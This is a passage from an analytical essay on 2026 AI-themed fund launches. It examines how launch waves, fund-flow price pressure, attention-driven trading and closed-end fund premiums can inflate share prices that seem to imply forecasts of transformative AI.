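Harbor's president said at the launch that AI had become "its own asset class". Within days the company had also launched a fund for businesses that supply AI with electricity (Abboud, 2026, *Harbor Launches the Strategy for AI’s Biggest Bottleneck*). According to Ultumus, the same batch of listings included a Harbor fund that holds only three-month Treasury bills, which are among the safest investments. An issuer can offer all of these funds without any view of the future, because it earns its fee whichever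 one savers choose.

### How the funds have done

Ben-David and colleagues' data end in 2019, so the 2021 wave is a new test of their result. That wave did have a run-up. Morningstar's *5 Top Thematic ETFs and the 5 Worst* reports that 70% of European thematic ETFs beat global shares in the year to mid-May 2021, and that the best, a blockchain fund, returned 113%. Morningstar's *Global Thematic Funds Landscape 2022* (2022) reports that more than half of thematic funds worldwide survived and beat the global market over the three years to the end of 2021.

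Then the results reversed. Morningstar's *Should you invest in thematic ETFs* found that only 9% of thematic funds survived and beat global shares over the three years to mid-2024. In the first half of 2024, more thematic funds closed than opened, for the first time since 2008. The 9% is an imperfect measure of how the 2021 launches did, because it includes older funds and leaves out those launched in the second half of 2021. But the figure would be unlikely to be that low if the new funds had done well.

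Success rates over longer periods are also low, partly because many funds close. Morningstar's *Global Thematic Funds Landscape 2024* (2024) reports that of the thematic funds on sale worldwide in mid-2009, 60% had closed fifteen years later and 9% had survived and beaten the market. Morningstar's *First Year of Outflows for Thematic ETFs* puts the success rate in Europe at 5%. These comparisons use raw returns, so they don't account for the funds' risk.

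However, Morningstar's *Thematic Investing Performance and Rotation Insights*, with data to September 2025, found that nine theme indexes beat the global market and four trailed it. An index pays no fees and does not close when investors lose interest, so these results overstate how well fund owners did. But they show that a popular theme can beat the market even when most funds built on such themes fail.

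No AI fund launched since 2023 has a five-year record yet. MarketWatch reports that AI shares made big gains in 2026 before a rocky October, so funds that already held them shared in those gains. The August funds launched later and have started poorly. The SpaceXAI fund lost 14.4% between 13 August and 4 November, according to Trackinsight. The Anthropic fund fell 10.5% in the month to mid-November, according to AktienCheck's *Anthropic AI Lab Ecosystem ETF*. A few months is far too short to test a five-year pattern, especially when AI shares in general were falling.

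The size of the SpaceXAI fund is more informative. It held about €2.1 million, which brings in roughly €12,000 a year at a fee of 0.59%. Issuers normally close funds that stay too small to cover their costs. A launch shows what an issuer hopes savers will buy, but savers had bought very little of this fund.

### What a launch wave does to an implied forecast

A wave of launches is good evidence that a theme has recently risen and that issuers expect demand for it. It also predicts weak returns relative to the market. Specialized funds lose an average of 5.9% a year in their first five years, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 3% to 9%.

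The invented firm from earlier was worth 100 without transformative AI and 400 with it, so its price of 130 implied a 10% probability. Suppose a new thematic fund holds the shares, and any risk-adjusted loss over the next five years equals the overpricing on launch day. The next table applies different estimates of that loss from Ben-David and colleagues.

| Estimate used | Loss over five years | Corrected price | Implied probability |
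|---|---|---|---|
| Funds launched after smaller rises | 0% | 130 | 10% |
| Every fund counted equally | 16% | 109 | 3% |
| Allowing for unprofitable, fast-growing companies | 18% | 106 | 2% |
| Main estimate | 26% | 97 | none |
| Funds launched after larger rises | 29% | 92 | none |

The main estimate here is 26% rather than 30% because each month's loss is taken from a smaller sum. In the last two rows the corrected price is below 100, so the whole premium for transformative AI disappears. The correction is rough because it applies an average across hundreds of funds to a single firm, and because some of the historical losses may have been bad luck that no buyer could have foreseen. But it shows that ordinary enthusiasm could easily account for a premium that looks like a forecast.

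Investors cannot use a wave of fund launches to date a market peak. Ben-David and colleagues note large batches of specialized launches in 2006 and 2011. US shares peaked the year after the 2006 batch, but the 2011 batch came early in a rise that lasted most of the decade. Morningstar's *Guide to Thematic Funds* finds spikes in launches near earlier market peaks, but also an unusually large number from 2014 onwards, during one of the longest bull markets in history. Anyone who sold in 2014 because of the new funds would have missed years of gains.

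Fund launches also aren't direct evidence of whether a technology will work. In 2020 issuers launched funds for covid vaccines and for working from home. The vaccines worked and many people still work from home, but savers could still have paid too much for the shares. A wave of AI funds is similarly compatible with transformative AI, a large but ordinary computer boom, or disappointment.

### Whether AI is an exception

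The 30% loss is an average, and results varied widely. The median of the 95 thematic funds lagged the market by about 3.4% a year over its first five years, before adjusting for risk. About a quarter of the funds matched or beat the market, and the top 5% beat it by at least 3.6% a year. The top 5% of sector funds beat it by nearly 10% a year. AI could turn out to be one of the winners.

The 2026 funds also differ from those in the study. Ben-David and colleagues left out funds whose managers choose the shares, a rule that would exclude all five of Harbor's. They also left out funds that invest mainly abroad. The memory fund, for example, gave Americans access to South Korean companies whose shares they could not easily buy at the time. Such access makes a fund more useful than one that repackages shares anyone can buy, though buyers may still pay too much for its holdings.

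Timing within a boom matters even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shares in a theme beat the market by 15% a year for six years, lose 30% relative to it in each of the next two years, and then keep pace with it. Issuers launch more funds in each year of the rise.

| Years into the rise | Funds launched | Result after five years, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +101% |
| 1 | 10 | +101% |
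| 2 | 15 | +22% |
| 3 | 20 | −25% |
| 4 | 30 | −35% |
| 5 | 40 | −44% |
| 6 | 50 | −51% |

The average fund loses 24% relative to the market, close to what Ben-David and colleagues found. But the earliest buyers double their money relative to everyone else's, and launches rise every year until the peak. Someone in the second or third year would see a record number of launches and could not tell whether the best returns were already over.

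The evidence is less encouraging for AI in 2026 than for the average thematic fund, though, because the funds that lost most held the shares that had risen furthest and had the most favourable press. Both are true of AI, so anyone who says it is an exception should have to show why.

Earnings could show fairly soon that AI funds differ from earlier specialized funds. Those funds did badly while the earnings of the companies they held fell short of analysts' pre-launch forecasts. If AI companies match or exceed the forecasts made just before the 2026 launches, and analysts keep raising their forecasts for the next two years, the usual reason for the losses will be absent. Rapid growth alone would not be enough, because share prices may already reflect it.

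What AI fund holders do after bad years would help to test whether they want insurance. If they do, they should keep their money in, unlike past buyers of specialized funds, who left. High AI share prices could then reflect fear more than extrapolation, and the correction for launches would be too large.

It would also help to compare AI shares with shares that had risen as much and had equally good press but that no new fund had bought. Ben-David and colleagues compared specialized funds with broad-based ones, which doesn't separate the effect of a launch from that of the earlier rise, so the launch may add little to what the rise already predicts. If so, an analyst who has marked AI shares down because of their rise should not mark them down again because of the launches.

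Returns will take the longest to become conclusive. The estimates from 2010 to 2019 imply that even for a portfolio of many new thematic funds, five years of data would leave a margin of error of about 0.5% a month, which is as large as the average loss. A single theme would probably be noisier. The AI funds launched in 2026 could therefore match the market exactly until 2031 without their returns alone showing that AI was different.

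## Separating fund flows from beliefs

The returns of the 2026 AI funds may not be conclusive for years, but ETFs publish their holdings and number of shares every trading day. A reader can use those figures to estimate how much of a price rise came from savers' money flowing into the funds, and how much could reflect beliefs about AI.

### How an inflow raises prices

When savers rush to buy an ETF, its shares trade slightly above the value of the stocks it holds. Trading firms known as authorized participants can profit from the gap by buying those stocks, exchanging them with the ETF company for new ETF shares, and selling the new shares to savers. Their buying raises the prices of the stocks, especially thinly traded ones. The ETF's reported return then rises, other savers notice, and more money comes in.

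The best evidence for this chain comes from *Self-Inflated Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2025), which uses the daily holdings of 1,146 US equity ETFs between 2017 and 2024. Most of these funds invested new money on the day it arrived, in proportion to their existing holdings.

News can move flows and prices together. A breakthrough in robotics could raise robotics shares and draw savers into robotics funds on the same day, making it look as if the money had moved the price. So van der Beck and colleagues compared funds that had similar flows but held shares that were easier or harder to buy. Good news should raise the returns of both groups. Returns rose steadily with same-day inflows among the tenth of funds whose purchases were hardest for the market to absorb, but had almost no relation to flows among the tenth whose purchases were easiest to absorb. Price pressure would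 produce this pattern, which also suggests that a day's flow contains little information about what the shares are worth.

### Fund illiquidity

To rank the funds, van der Beck and colleagues defined a measure called fund illiquidity:

fund illiquidity = (*A* ÷ *V*) × (sum of *w*² ÷ *v* − 1)

*A* is the fund's assets and *V* is the value of a day's trading in all the shares it holds. For each share, *w* is its weight in the fund and *v* is its part of *V*.

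A hypothetical fund has $500 million, half in a large company whose shares trade $900 million a day and half in a small one whose shares trade $100 million. The bracket is 0.25 ÷ 0.9 + 0.25 ÷ 0.1 − 1 = 1.78, and *A* ÷ *V* is 0.5, so fund illiquidity is 0.89. If savers add 1%, the fund buys $2.5 million of each company, which is 0.3% of a day's trading in the large one and 2.5% in the small one. The average is about 1.4%. If the fund had split its money in proportion to trading volume, it would have bought 0.5% of a day's trading in each. The difference is 0.89 percentage points, which matches the formula.

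Half of the index-tracking ETFs in the study score 0.05 or less. The ARK Innovation ETF scores 4.2, and a global robotics and automation fund scores 2.8, which puts it among the ten most illiquid ETFs in the country. Scores rise mainly because funds grow and keep buying the same shares. When a fund's assets increase by 1%, the bracket in the formula falls by less than 0.1%.

A fund's flows may move prices even if its score is low. The measure counts only the price pressure that a more liquid mix of the same stocks would have avoided, so a fund that tracks the S&P 500 scores close to zero however large it is, and so does a fund that holds a single stock. For such funds, it is much harder to distinguish price pressure from the beliefs of people who wanted exactly those stocks.

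### What a large purchase does to a price

Van der Beck and colleagues estimate that buying 1% of a stock's daily volume raises its price by 5 to 10 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. They regressed each fund's daily return on its flow, its illiquidity and the product of the two. The coefficient on the product was 0.085 in the main version, which means 8.5 basis points for each 1% of volume. Earlier studies of trading costs had found about 10 basis points.

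Suppose a fund buys 10% of a share's daily volume. If the effect grows in proportion to the purchase, the price rises by 50 to 100 basis points. Many studies of trading find instead that the effect grows with the square root of the purchase, so buying ten times as much moves the price only about three times as far. The figure of 5 to 10 basis points per 1% of daily volume comes from fitting a straight line, so multiplying it by the square root of ten, which gives 16 to 32, does not produce a valid estimate for the 10% purchase.

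The starting point also changes when van der Beck and colleagues fit a square-root curve to the same data. They report a coefficient of 0.027 in one place and 0.036 in another, so the table gives a range.

| Share of daily volume bought | Straight line | Square-root curve | Straight-line estimate scaled by square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5–10 basis points | 27–36 | 5–10 |
| 10% | 50–100 | 85–114 | 16–32 |
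| 50% | 250–500 | 191–255 | 35–71 |

The square-root curve fits much better than the straight line. It also removes an oddity in the straight-line results, where actively managed funds seem to move prices twice as far as index funds, probably because active funds make smaller trades. The last column mixes the two models, and the data don't support it. For a purchase of 10% of volume, the straight-line and square-root estimates are both near 1%. The choice between them matters more for very small or very large purchases.

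One percent is a small move for a share that may move by several percent in a day, but popular funds buy day after day, and van der Beck and colleagues found no significant reversal within 20 trading days. If a fund bought 10% of daily volume for 20 days and the effects simply added up, the price would rise by 10% to 23%, depending on the model. If the month's buying instead moved the price like a single order worth two days of trading, the square-root curve would give a rise of only 4% or 5%. The study measured daily purchases and doesn't show which estimate is right.

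The invented firm trades at 130 and is worth 100 without transformative AI and 400 with it, so its price implies a 10% probability of transformative AI. Removing price pressure of 4% lowers that probability to about 8%, and removing 23% lowers it to about 2%.

### Chasing returns that savers caused themselves

In the last step, savers see a high return and buy. In the ETF data, a return of 1% brings in extra money worth about 0.9% of the fund's assets, two-thirds of it within 30 days. The most recent returns have the largest effect, so even a brief price rise can attract money before the price falls back.

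To test whether savers ignore returns caused by fund flows, van der Beck and colleagues split each fund's past return into the part they estimate flows caused and the rest. Savers chased both, and responded about twice as strongly to the part caused by flows. When the researchers replaced that part with random numbers, the response disappeared.

For a fund with an illiquidity of 4, close to ARK Innovation's score, the straight-line estimate implies that an inflow of 1% adds 0.34% to the fund's return. That return attracts another 0.31% of inflows, which raises the return again, and so on, until the total inflow reaches about 1.4%. If we instead use the stronger estimate of how investors respond to returns caused by flows, the total reaches 2.5%. For a typical index fund, with a score of 0.05, this feedback adds almost nothing.

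Most of the distortion in a fund's return comes from other funds that hold the same shares. Van der Beck and colleagues found that a fund's own flows accounted for monthly differences in returns of about 0.3 percentage points, while all ETFs' flows together accounted for 1.2 points. Total returns differed by about 4.4 points. Anyone checking an AI fund should therefore add up the purchases of every fund that holds its main shares, especially when several new funds are buying the same chip suppliers.

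If flows had pushed prices above what the shares were worth, we would expect poor returns later. The ETF data cover too short a period to test this, so van der Beck and colleagues used data on mutual funds from 2000 to 2024. They called a fund inflated if it had beaten the market by at least 50% and had a fund illiquidity above 1. When inflated funds owned more than 5% of a company's shares, those shares went on to lose up to 30% over three years. The 30% comes from the paper's introduction, but its chart labels the returns as annual, which would mean a three-year loss of about two-thirds, so the smaller figure is safer to use.

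The losses did not appear in the first quarter, so they don't help in timing a fall. Nor did they appear in shares owned by ordinary funds with large inflows. Proto Labs, a maker of custom parts, was one of the companies affected. Its shares fell from $216 to $50 in 2021 as savers pulled money out of ARK Innovation, which held 12% of the company.

Inflated funds help make the shares they hold expensive, whereas the new funds in the studies of fund launches bought shares that were already expensive. The evidence for this effect is thinner, though, because the main test of fund returns after the largest run-ups has only 193 observations, and a few very large failures could account for much of the result.

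An older and broader study, *Dumb Money* (2008) by Andrea Frazzini and Owen Lamont, points in the same direction. It used flows into mutual funds to measure small investors' enthusiasm for individual shares. Shares popular by this measure later had low returns, and savers who moved money between funds made themselves poorer in the long run. If inflows had reflected good forecasts, these shares should have done well.

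The two studies differ on how much the inflow itself matters. Among mutual funds that had beaten the market by 50%, van der Beck and colleagues found that past inflows did not reliably predict poor returns after accounting for illiquidity. Their sample is probably too small to rule out a weaker effect like the one Frazzini and Lamont found. A large inflow into an AI fund is a mild warning about the prices of the shares it holds, and a much stronger one if those shares are illiquid.

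### Money moving into shares as a whole

Flows into one theme might only shift money between companies, without lifting the whole market. Many economists used to think that flows could hardly move the market as a whole, because every buyer needs a seller and plenty of investors should be willing to sell when shares become expensive.

Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen argued otherwise in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021). They estimated that moving a dollar from bonds into shares raises the total value of the market by about five dollars. To see how this is possible, suppose funds own every share and must keep 80% of their money in shares. They hold $80 of shares and $20 of bonds and cash. Savers then add $1.25, expecting $1 of it to go into shares. There are no more shares to buy, so the funds together now hold $21.25 in bonds and cash. To keep 80% of their money in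 shares, their shares must be worth four times that, or $85, so the price has to rise until the existing shares are worth $5 more.

Real investors are more flexible than these funds, but the five-dollar figure is an estimate from data, so the main objection is to how Gabaix and Koijen estimated it. They needed flows unrelated to news, so they looked for unusual buying by large groups of investors, after removing the movements that all groups shared. Nobody can observe directly whether the remaining purchases still respond to news about the economy. If they do, some of the five dollars reflects that news.

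The estimate is also hard to apply to a boom. Chaudhry and Li (2025), cited by van der Beck and colleagues, find that each dollar moves prices less when the flow is larger. Companies can also sell new shares when prices are high, as Anthropic did in November, and those shares absorb some of the money. Multiplying a record inflow by five would therefore be unwise. Still, even if each dollar added only one or two dollars to the market's value, a rise in the whole market could come partly from people putting more savings into shares, with no change in anyone's forecast.

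### The Roundhill Memory ETF

The Roundhill Memory ETF, the largest AI fund success of 2026, shows how to separate money from prices. It launched on 2 April and reached $5 billion in 25 trading days, by which time it had risen 88%, according to *DRAM Crosses $5B, One Day Shy of IBIT's Record* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Roundhill DRAM ETF Hits $6 Billion in Five Weeks* that the fund took in another $1 billion the next day, after chip shares rose around the world. Much of the money that spring therefore arrived after the price had risen.

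The number of fund shares is a better guide to flows than assets, which also move with prices. It equals assets divided by the price per share, and it changes only when money comes in or goes out. The May figures are from Pensions & Investments' *DRAM* (2026), and the later ones are from Roy's *Investors Pour $25B Into Semiconductor ETFs as DRAM Plunges 40%* (2026). They are approximate because the June price and assets may be a few days apart and the July price is the lowest of the day.

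| Date | Price of one fund share | Assets | Fund shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | $49.99 | $6.2 billion | 125 million |
| Late June | $80.72 | $25.9 billion | 320 million |
| 17 July | $48.64 | $23.4 billion | 480 million |

Between May and late June, the fund's assets grew fourfold while its price rose by about 60%. Price gains alone would have taken the fund to about $10 billion, so most of the growth came from new savers.

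In the next few weeks the price fell by 40%, but assets fell by only $2.5 billion, because savers put in $8.8 billion while the fund lost about $11 billion on its holdings. Savers were buying faster than at almost any other time, but someone who looked only at the price would have assumed they were rushing to withdraw their money, and someone who looked only at assets would have seen a pause.

Savers added about $20 billion between 8 May and 17 July, but the price ended the period slightly lower. Their buying may have kept it from falling further.

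In May, 73% of the fund's portfolio was in Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Memory Pricing Cycle That Could Crush This AI ETF Before Year-End* (2026). These are among the most heavily traded companies in the industry. If the fund still had that mix in July and split it equally among the three, inflows of $8.8 billion over 18 trading days meant buying about $120 million of each stock a day. Assuming each stock traded $5 billion a day, the fund was buying 2.4% of volume, enough to raise the price by 2% to 10% over the whole period if the daily effects added up. That is much less than the 40% fall in the fund's price. The effect on smaller companies in the fund could have been greater.

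Other chip funds had the same experience between 22 June and 17 July, by Roy's figures.

| Fund | Change in price | Net inflow |
|---|---|---|
| Roundhill Memory | −40% | $8.8 billion |
| iShares Semiconductor | −24% | $8.5 billion |
| VanEck Semiconductor | −20% | $2.3 billion |
| Direxion Daily Semiconductor Bull 3X | −61% | $5.1 billion |

Roundhill's chief executive, Dave Mazza, took the inflows as a sign of conviction. The memory fund took in $10.4 billion between its peak and the low on 29 July, which he called "the opposite of what performance chasing looks like" in The Daily Upside's *The DRAMa Behind Wall Street’s Fastest Selling ETF*. He has a point, since savers who react mainly to the last few weeks' returns, as those in van der Beck and colleagues' data do, should have stopped buying. But Mazza's firm earns 0.65% a year on the money, and even on 17 July the fund was about 75%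 above its launch price. People who bought then could have been chasing the return since April, and the recent fall could have made the fund look like a bargain.

Whatever their reasons, the fund's investors bought at bad moments. Morningstar calculated that the fund returned 80% between 1 April and 3 August, while the average dollar in it lost 20%. The gap arises because so little money was in the fund during the early gains.

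The fund's later decline is harder to break down. Assets peaked at $28.2 billion in August and had almost halved by 9 November, according to *메모리 열풍 주춤…'DRAM' 3개월 새 자산 반토막* (황, 2026), a report from the South Korean news agency Newspim. Benzinga's *DRAM ETF Outflows Surge* (2026) reports withdrawals of $857 million over five days in late August, which is about 3% of the peak and a small part of the roughly $14 billion decline.

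Without a full record of the autumn's flows, we can only work out what different price falls would imply. If the price fell by 30% after the August peak, losses would have reduced assets to about $20 billion, and net withdrawals must have removed roughly another $5 billion. If the price fell by almost half, there need not have been any net withdrawals. Newspim reported an 18% drop in the fund in early November, so falling prices certainly caused some of the decline, and the halving of assets is not evidence that half the savers changed their minds about AI.

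Micron's shares fell by about a quarter between June and late August although, according to Benzinga, its revenue had risen above $40 billion and its managers expected more than $50 billion next. Perhaps investors had expected even better results, or perhaps the June price was too high. Withdrawals from this fund cannot explain the fall in June and July, because investors were still pouring money into it.

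### Broad funds during the autumn fall

US ETFs took in $202.4 billion in November 2026, close to October's $203.8 billion, while the S&P 500 fell 3.1% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 4.65%. *U.S. ETF inflows hit $202B for second straight month* (Randall, 2026) reports these figures from the bank TD Securities. Stock funds received $177.6 billion of the total. Index funds took in $145 billion, up from $100.5 billion in October, and one Vanguard S&P 500 fund took in $45.4 billion.

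If every dollar had been new demand for shares, Gabaix and Koijen's estimate implies that the market's value would have risen by nearly $900 billion, but prices fell. Selling elsewhere, or worse news about the future, could have outweighed the inflow. But much of the money was probably not new demand. TD Securities warned that investors may have been moving from individual shares into funds, or selling at a loss to reduce their taxes and buying an ETF as a replacement. Someone who sells $10,000 of Microsoft and buys an S&P 500 fund adds $10,000 to ETF inflows without adding to total demand for shares.

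These flows therefore reflect a forecast about AI even less than the memory fund's do. A saver who buys the whole index ends up with a large holding in AI companies without having chosen them. Some narrower flows look more like bets on AI. *ETF market surges past $15 trillion in a selloff-driven week* (Randall, 2026) reports that technology funds took in $4 billion in the week to 20 November, while industrial, energy and health care funds had their largest withdrawals of the past year. This suggests some investors expected technology shares to recover.

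Fund inflows are weak evidence of when investors expected AI to transform the economy. EconoTimes' *SOXL Draws $2.7 Billion as Traders Seek Leveraged Chip Exposure* (2026) reports that Direxion's SOXL fund, which aims to triple each day's move in an index of chip shares, received about $2.7 billion in one week. Because the fund targets daily rather than annual returns, it suits someone with a view about next week. A person who expected AI to transform the economy in the 2030s would have little reason to choose it.

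### Checking the order and the liquidity

Someone who sees a large inflow into an AI fund can first check whether the money came before or after the price rose, by comparing daily changes in the number of fund shares with daily returns. Monthly totals are too coarse for this, because investors often react within days. Money that came after the rise cannot have caused it, and it adds little to a forecast because the investors were responding to a price that everyone could already see.

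When money enters a fund before its holdings rise in price, the fund's purchases may have caused the rise, or the buyers may have had relevant information. It helps to check how easily the market could absorb the purchases. The reader can divide the fund's daily purchases of each main holding by that share's daily trading volume, including other funds' purchases where possible.

| | Thinly traded holdings | Heavily traded holdings |
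|---|---|---|
| Money came before the rise | Price pressure is likely, so the price needs a correction | Pressure is probably small, so something else caused most of the rise |
| Money came after the rise | The money did not start the rise but may be prolonging it | The money adds little to what the price already showed |

When flow and return fall on the same day, the order gives no answer and the liquidity has to decide.

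Suppose a fund takes in $2 billion over 20 trading days while the shares it holds rise by 25%. If those shares trade $1 billion a day in total, and the fund holds them in proportion to their trading volume, its purchases make up 10% of daily volume. The earlier estimates imply that this would raise prices by between 4% and 23%, so the inflow could account for nearly all of the rise or less than a fifth of it. If the shares trade $50 billion a day, the same inflow is 0.2% of volume and would raise prices by about 3% at most. A change in investors' expectations is then a much better explanation for the other 22 points, though investors may have revised only their expectations for next year's chip sales.

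## Recognising trades driven by attention

Fund flows don't include people who buy shares directly. Many of these people buy a share because it caught their attention, without working out what the company is worth. This attention-driven trading can raise a share's price even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. AI companies are especially exposed to it because they are in the news almost every day.

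### Why attention leads to buying

Barber and Odean (2008) argue in *All That Glitters* that attention affects what individual investors buy more than what they sell. Buyers cannot study the thousands of shares available, so they mostly choose among those that have recently caught their attention, while sellers usually consider only the shares they already own. At one large discount brokerage, the median household held shares in fewer than three companies, and almost nobody sold short (sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). News about a company therefore reaches many people who could buy its shares and few who could sell them. Whether the news is good or bad, individual investors should buy more of the company's shares than they sell.

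Barber and Odean tested this with trading records from the 1990s, covering customers of three brokerages and 43 professional money managers. They could not observe what investors were thinking about, so they used three signs of attention:

- the day's trading in a share, divided by its daily average over the past year
- the share's return on the previous day
- whether the Dow Jones News Service mentioned the company that day

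For each group of shares they then calculated

buy-sell imbalance = (purchases − sales) ÷ (purchases + sales)

An imbalance of zero means equal numbers of purchases and sales, and 33% means two purchases for every sale. These results are for the large discount brokerage.

| Shares | Buy-sell imbalance |
|---|---|
| Trading unusually light (lowest 10%) | −18% |
| Trading unusually heavy (highest 5%) | +30% |
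| Worst returns the day before (lowest 5%) | +29% |
| Moderately good returns the day before | +2% |
| Best returns the day before (highest 5%) | +24% |
| Not in the news | +3% |
| In the news | +9% |

Individual customers bought heavily after a stock had a very good day and even more heavily after a very bad one. Among professionals, trend followers bought the previous day's winners and sold its losers, bargain hunters did the reverse, and no group bought both. Professionals also did not lean towards buying when trading was heavy. The results for individuals are weaker when trades are weighted by value, because wealthier customers then have more influence, but individuals were still net buyers when trading was unusually heavy.

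Investors may therefore buy after a large fall mainly because the fall was publicised. The heavy buying of the Roundhill Memory ETF during its fall in the summer of 2026 may be an example. Barber and Odean studied individual shares over single days, so their result does not transfer directly to a fund over several weeks. But it suggests that investors could have bought the fund because it was in the news, without having any view about memory chips or transformative AI.

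### What happens to the price afterwards

If attention-driven buyers knew something the market didn't, the price should on average keep its gains. Data from the trading app Robinhood offered a good way to test this, because the app used to publish how many of its users held each share. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022) used these counts in *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns* to find the shares that users were rushing into. The data ran from May 2018 to August 2020, according to *Herding off the Cliff at Robinhood?*, LeCompte's summary of an early draft.

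Barber and colleagues also looked at outages of the Robinhood app. An outage is unrelated to any particular company's prospects, so the shares whose trading drops most during one are probably those that Robinhood users favour. Trading dropped most in high-attention shares. The users' relative inexperience may explain part of this, but the researchers also found that features of the app contributed.

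Barber and colleagues report that the shares Robinhood users bought most heavily each day lost an average of 4.7% over the next 20 days, relative to the return otherwise expected. UC Davis' *What Effect is Brokerage Robinhood Having on Stock Market?* reports a 9% loss over the month after the most extreme rushes to buy. Much of the loss came early, with the draft that LeCompte summarises finding losses of between 3.5% and 6.4% within five trading days, depending on how strictly it defined a rush.

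Such a loss has a modest effect on an implied forecast. The invented firm from earlier had an implied probability of 10% at its price of 130. If its shares were among the day's most popular and we expect them to fall by 4.7%, the corrected price is about 124 and the probability is 8%. If we expect a 9% fall, the probability is 6%. For a reader who has already corrected the price for fund purchases, subtracting the whole expected fall as well could count some of the same enthusiasm twice, because it may have reached the shares through funds.

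Heavy trading is an imperfect sign of attention, since two pension funds can trade a large block of shares without the public noticing. *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2009) instead uses Google searches, which probably come mostly from small investors. It found that from 2004 to 2008, an increase in searches for a company in the Russell 3000, an index covering nearly the whole US market, predicted a higher share price over the next two weeks and then a reversal within the year.

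Two weeks of gains after a burst of interest in an AI company are therefore weak evidence that the interest was justified. The gains can also take a long time to reverse, so someone reading the price today has to judge it without knowing whether it will fall back.

### When only the label changes

News about a company can both attract attention and contain real information, so their effects are hard to separate. A name change comes much closer to isolating the effect of attention. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that switched to internet-related "dotcom" names during the internet boom. Their shares rose about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. Companies with little internet business gained about as much as those with a lot.

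If the invented firm were trading at 100 and gained 74% from changing its name, its price of 174 would imply a 25% probability of transformative AI, even though neither its business nor anyone's view of the technology had changed.

Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the gains faded after the announcement, which seems to conflict with the studies of Robinhood and Google searches. The difference may arise because a burst of attention passes within days, while a name stays fashionable for as long as the boom lasts. *The Game of the Name*, a follow-up that Rau co-wrote, supports this explanation. After internet shares crashed in 2000, the label became a liability, and companies that removed "dotcom" from their names gained about 70% over the sixty days around the announcement. A price that has not fallen back may still contain a large error, so the lack of a reversal is weak evidence that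 buyers were right.

The 74% may not measure the effect of the name change alone. Managers chose when to rename their companies, and may have done so when other good news was coming. Some may have meant the new name to signal a planned move into internet business. But neither explanation easily accounts for the gains from dropping the name after the crash. Rau's interpretation is that investors in hot markets buy companies with "even a vague connection to the hot industry".

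The same check applies to a company that adds "AI" to its name. If the company announces no new product, customer or investment, a jump in its share price is evidence of how investors respond to the label. A company that really does change its business is harder to judge, because part of the jump may be justified. In that case, it helps to compare the increase in its market value with its planned spending on AI. A retailer that gains $500 million in market value after committing $5 million to computing equipment has probably gained most of it from the label.

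### One asset with two prices

If the same asset has two prices at once, no forecast can justify both, so a sceptic cannot explain the difference by saying that buyers foresaw something the researcher missed.

The best-known case dates from March 2000, when the networking company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its maker of handheld computers, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so the Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share were worth about $145. Yet a 3Com share cost only $81.81. Investors were in effect valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with plenty of cash, at minus $63 a share. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) examines this and similar deals.

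Buyers of Palm shares were overpaying, because they could get the same stake through 3Com for little more than half the price. 3Com's share price was therefore a better guide than Palm's to the prospects for handheld computers, though at $81.81 it could also have been too high.

Listed funds that own shares in private AI laboratories allow a similar test. The Fundrise Innovation Fund and Destiny Tech100 both hold stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and the rocket company SpaceX. Both are closed-end funds, with a fixed number of shares unless they issue more. Trading firms cannot exchange the holdings for new shares, as they can with an ETF, so the share price can drift far from the net asset value, the value of the fund's holdings per share.

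The March figures below come from Ji's *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides* (2026). The November figure for Destiny comes from a post on X, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026). The November figure for Fundrise comes from Financial Samurai (2026), a blog whose author owns shares in the fund and whose sponsors include Fundrise.

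| Date | Fund | Share price | Net asset value per share | Price ÷ asset value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After its March 2024 launch | Destiny | $105 (high) | under $5 | over 21 |
| 25 March 2026 | Fundrise | $575 (high) | $18.26 | 31 |
| 26 March 2026 | Fundrise | about $207 | $18.26 | 11 |
| 26 March 2026 | Destiny | $29.35 | $19.97 | 1.5 |
| 19 November 2026 | Destiny | $24.26 | about $37 (claimed) | 0.65 |
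| 20 November 2026 | Fundrise | $14.30 | $21.70 (June) | 0.66 |

Funds usually revalue a private company only when it raises money, so reported asset values are often out of date, which can make a premium look larger than it is. Destiny's premium averaged 235% over the year to May 2026, according to CEF Connect's *Destiny Tech100 Inc* (2026). But Destiny Tech100 (2026) reported that its asset value rose 76% in the last quarter of 2025. Buyers who expected that rise could sensibly have paid well above the earlier reported value.

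However, no plausible delay explains a share price of $575. By Financial Samurai's figures, Anthropic made up about 16.5% of the Fundrise fund's assets early in 2026, or $3 a share, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. If the fund's other holdings were valued correctly, $575 was a fair price only if Anthropic was worth about $70 trillion, twice what the United States produces in a year. Even if every holding was undervalued by the same factor, Anthropic had to be worth $12 trillion to justify the price. Investors in its public offering eight months later valued it at an eighth of that.

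Fear of losing out to AI cannot explain Fundrise's price either. On 26 March, someone who wanted shares in the AI laboratories as insurance could have bought Destiny at one and a half times its asset value instead of Fundrise at eleven times. The two funds held different mixes of companies, but that could not justify a gap anywhere near that large.

The later fall is also hard to read as a forecast. Between March and November, the Fundrise fund's shares lost more than 97% of their peak price while Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled. Anyone using the fund to gauge confidence in the laboratories would have got the direction wrong. The supply of shares explains the fall better. People who had invested before the listing could not sell until August, so new buyers competed for a small number of shares. In September the fund announced that it might issue up to $1 billion of new shares. Anthropic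 was also about to list, which would let investors buy its shares directly. On 19 November, shortly before Anthropic began trading, the Fundrise fund fell 8.6% and Destiny fell 4.8%, according to EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026).

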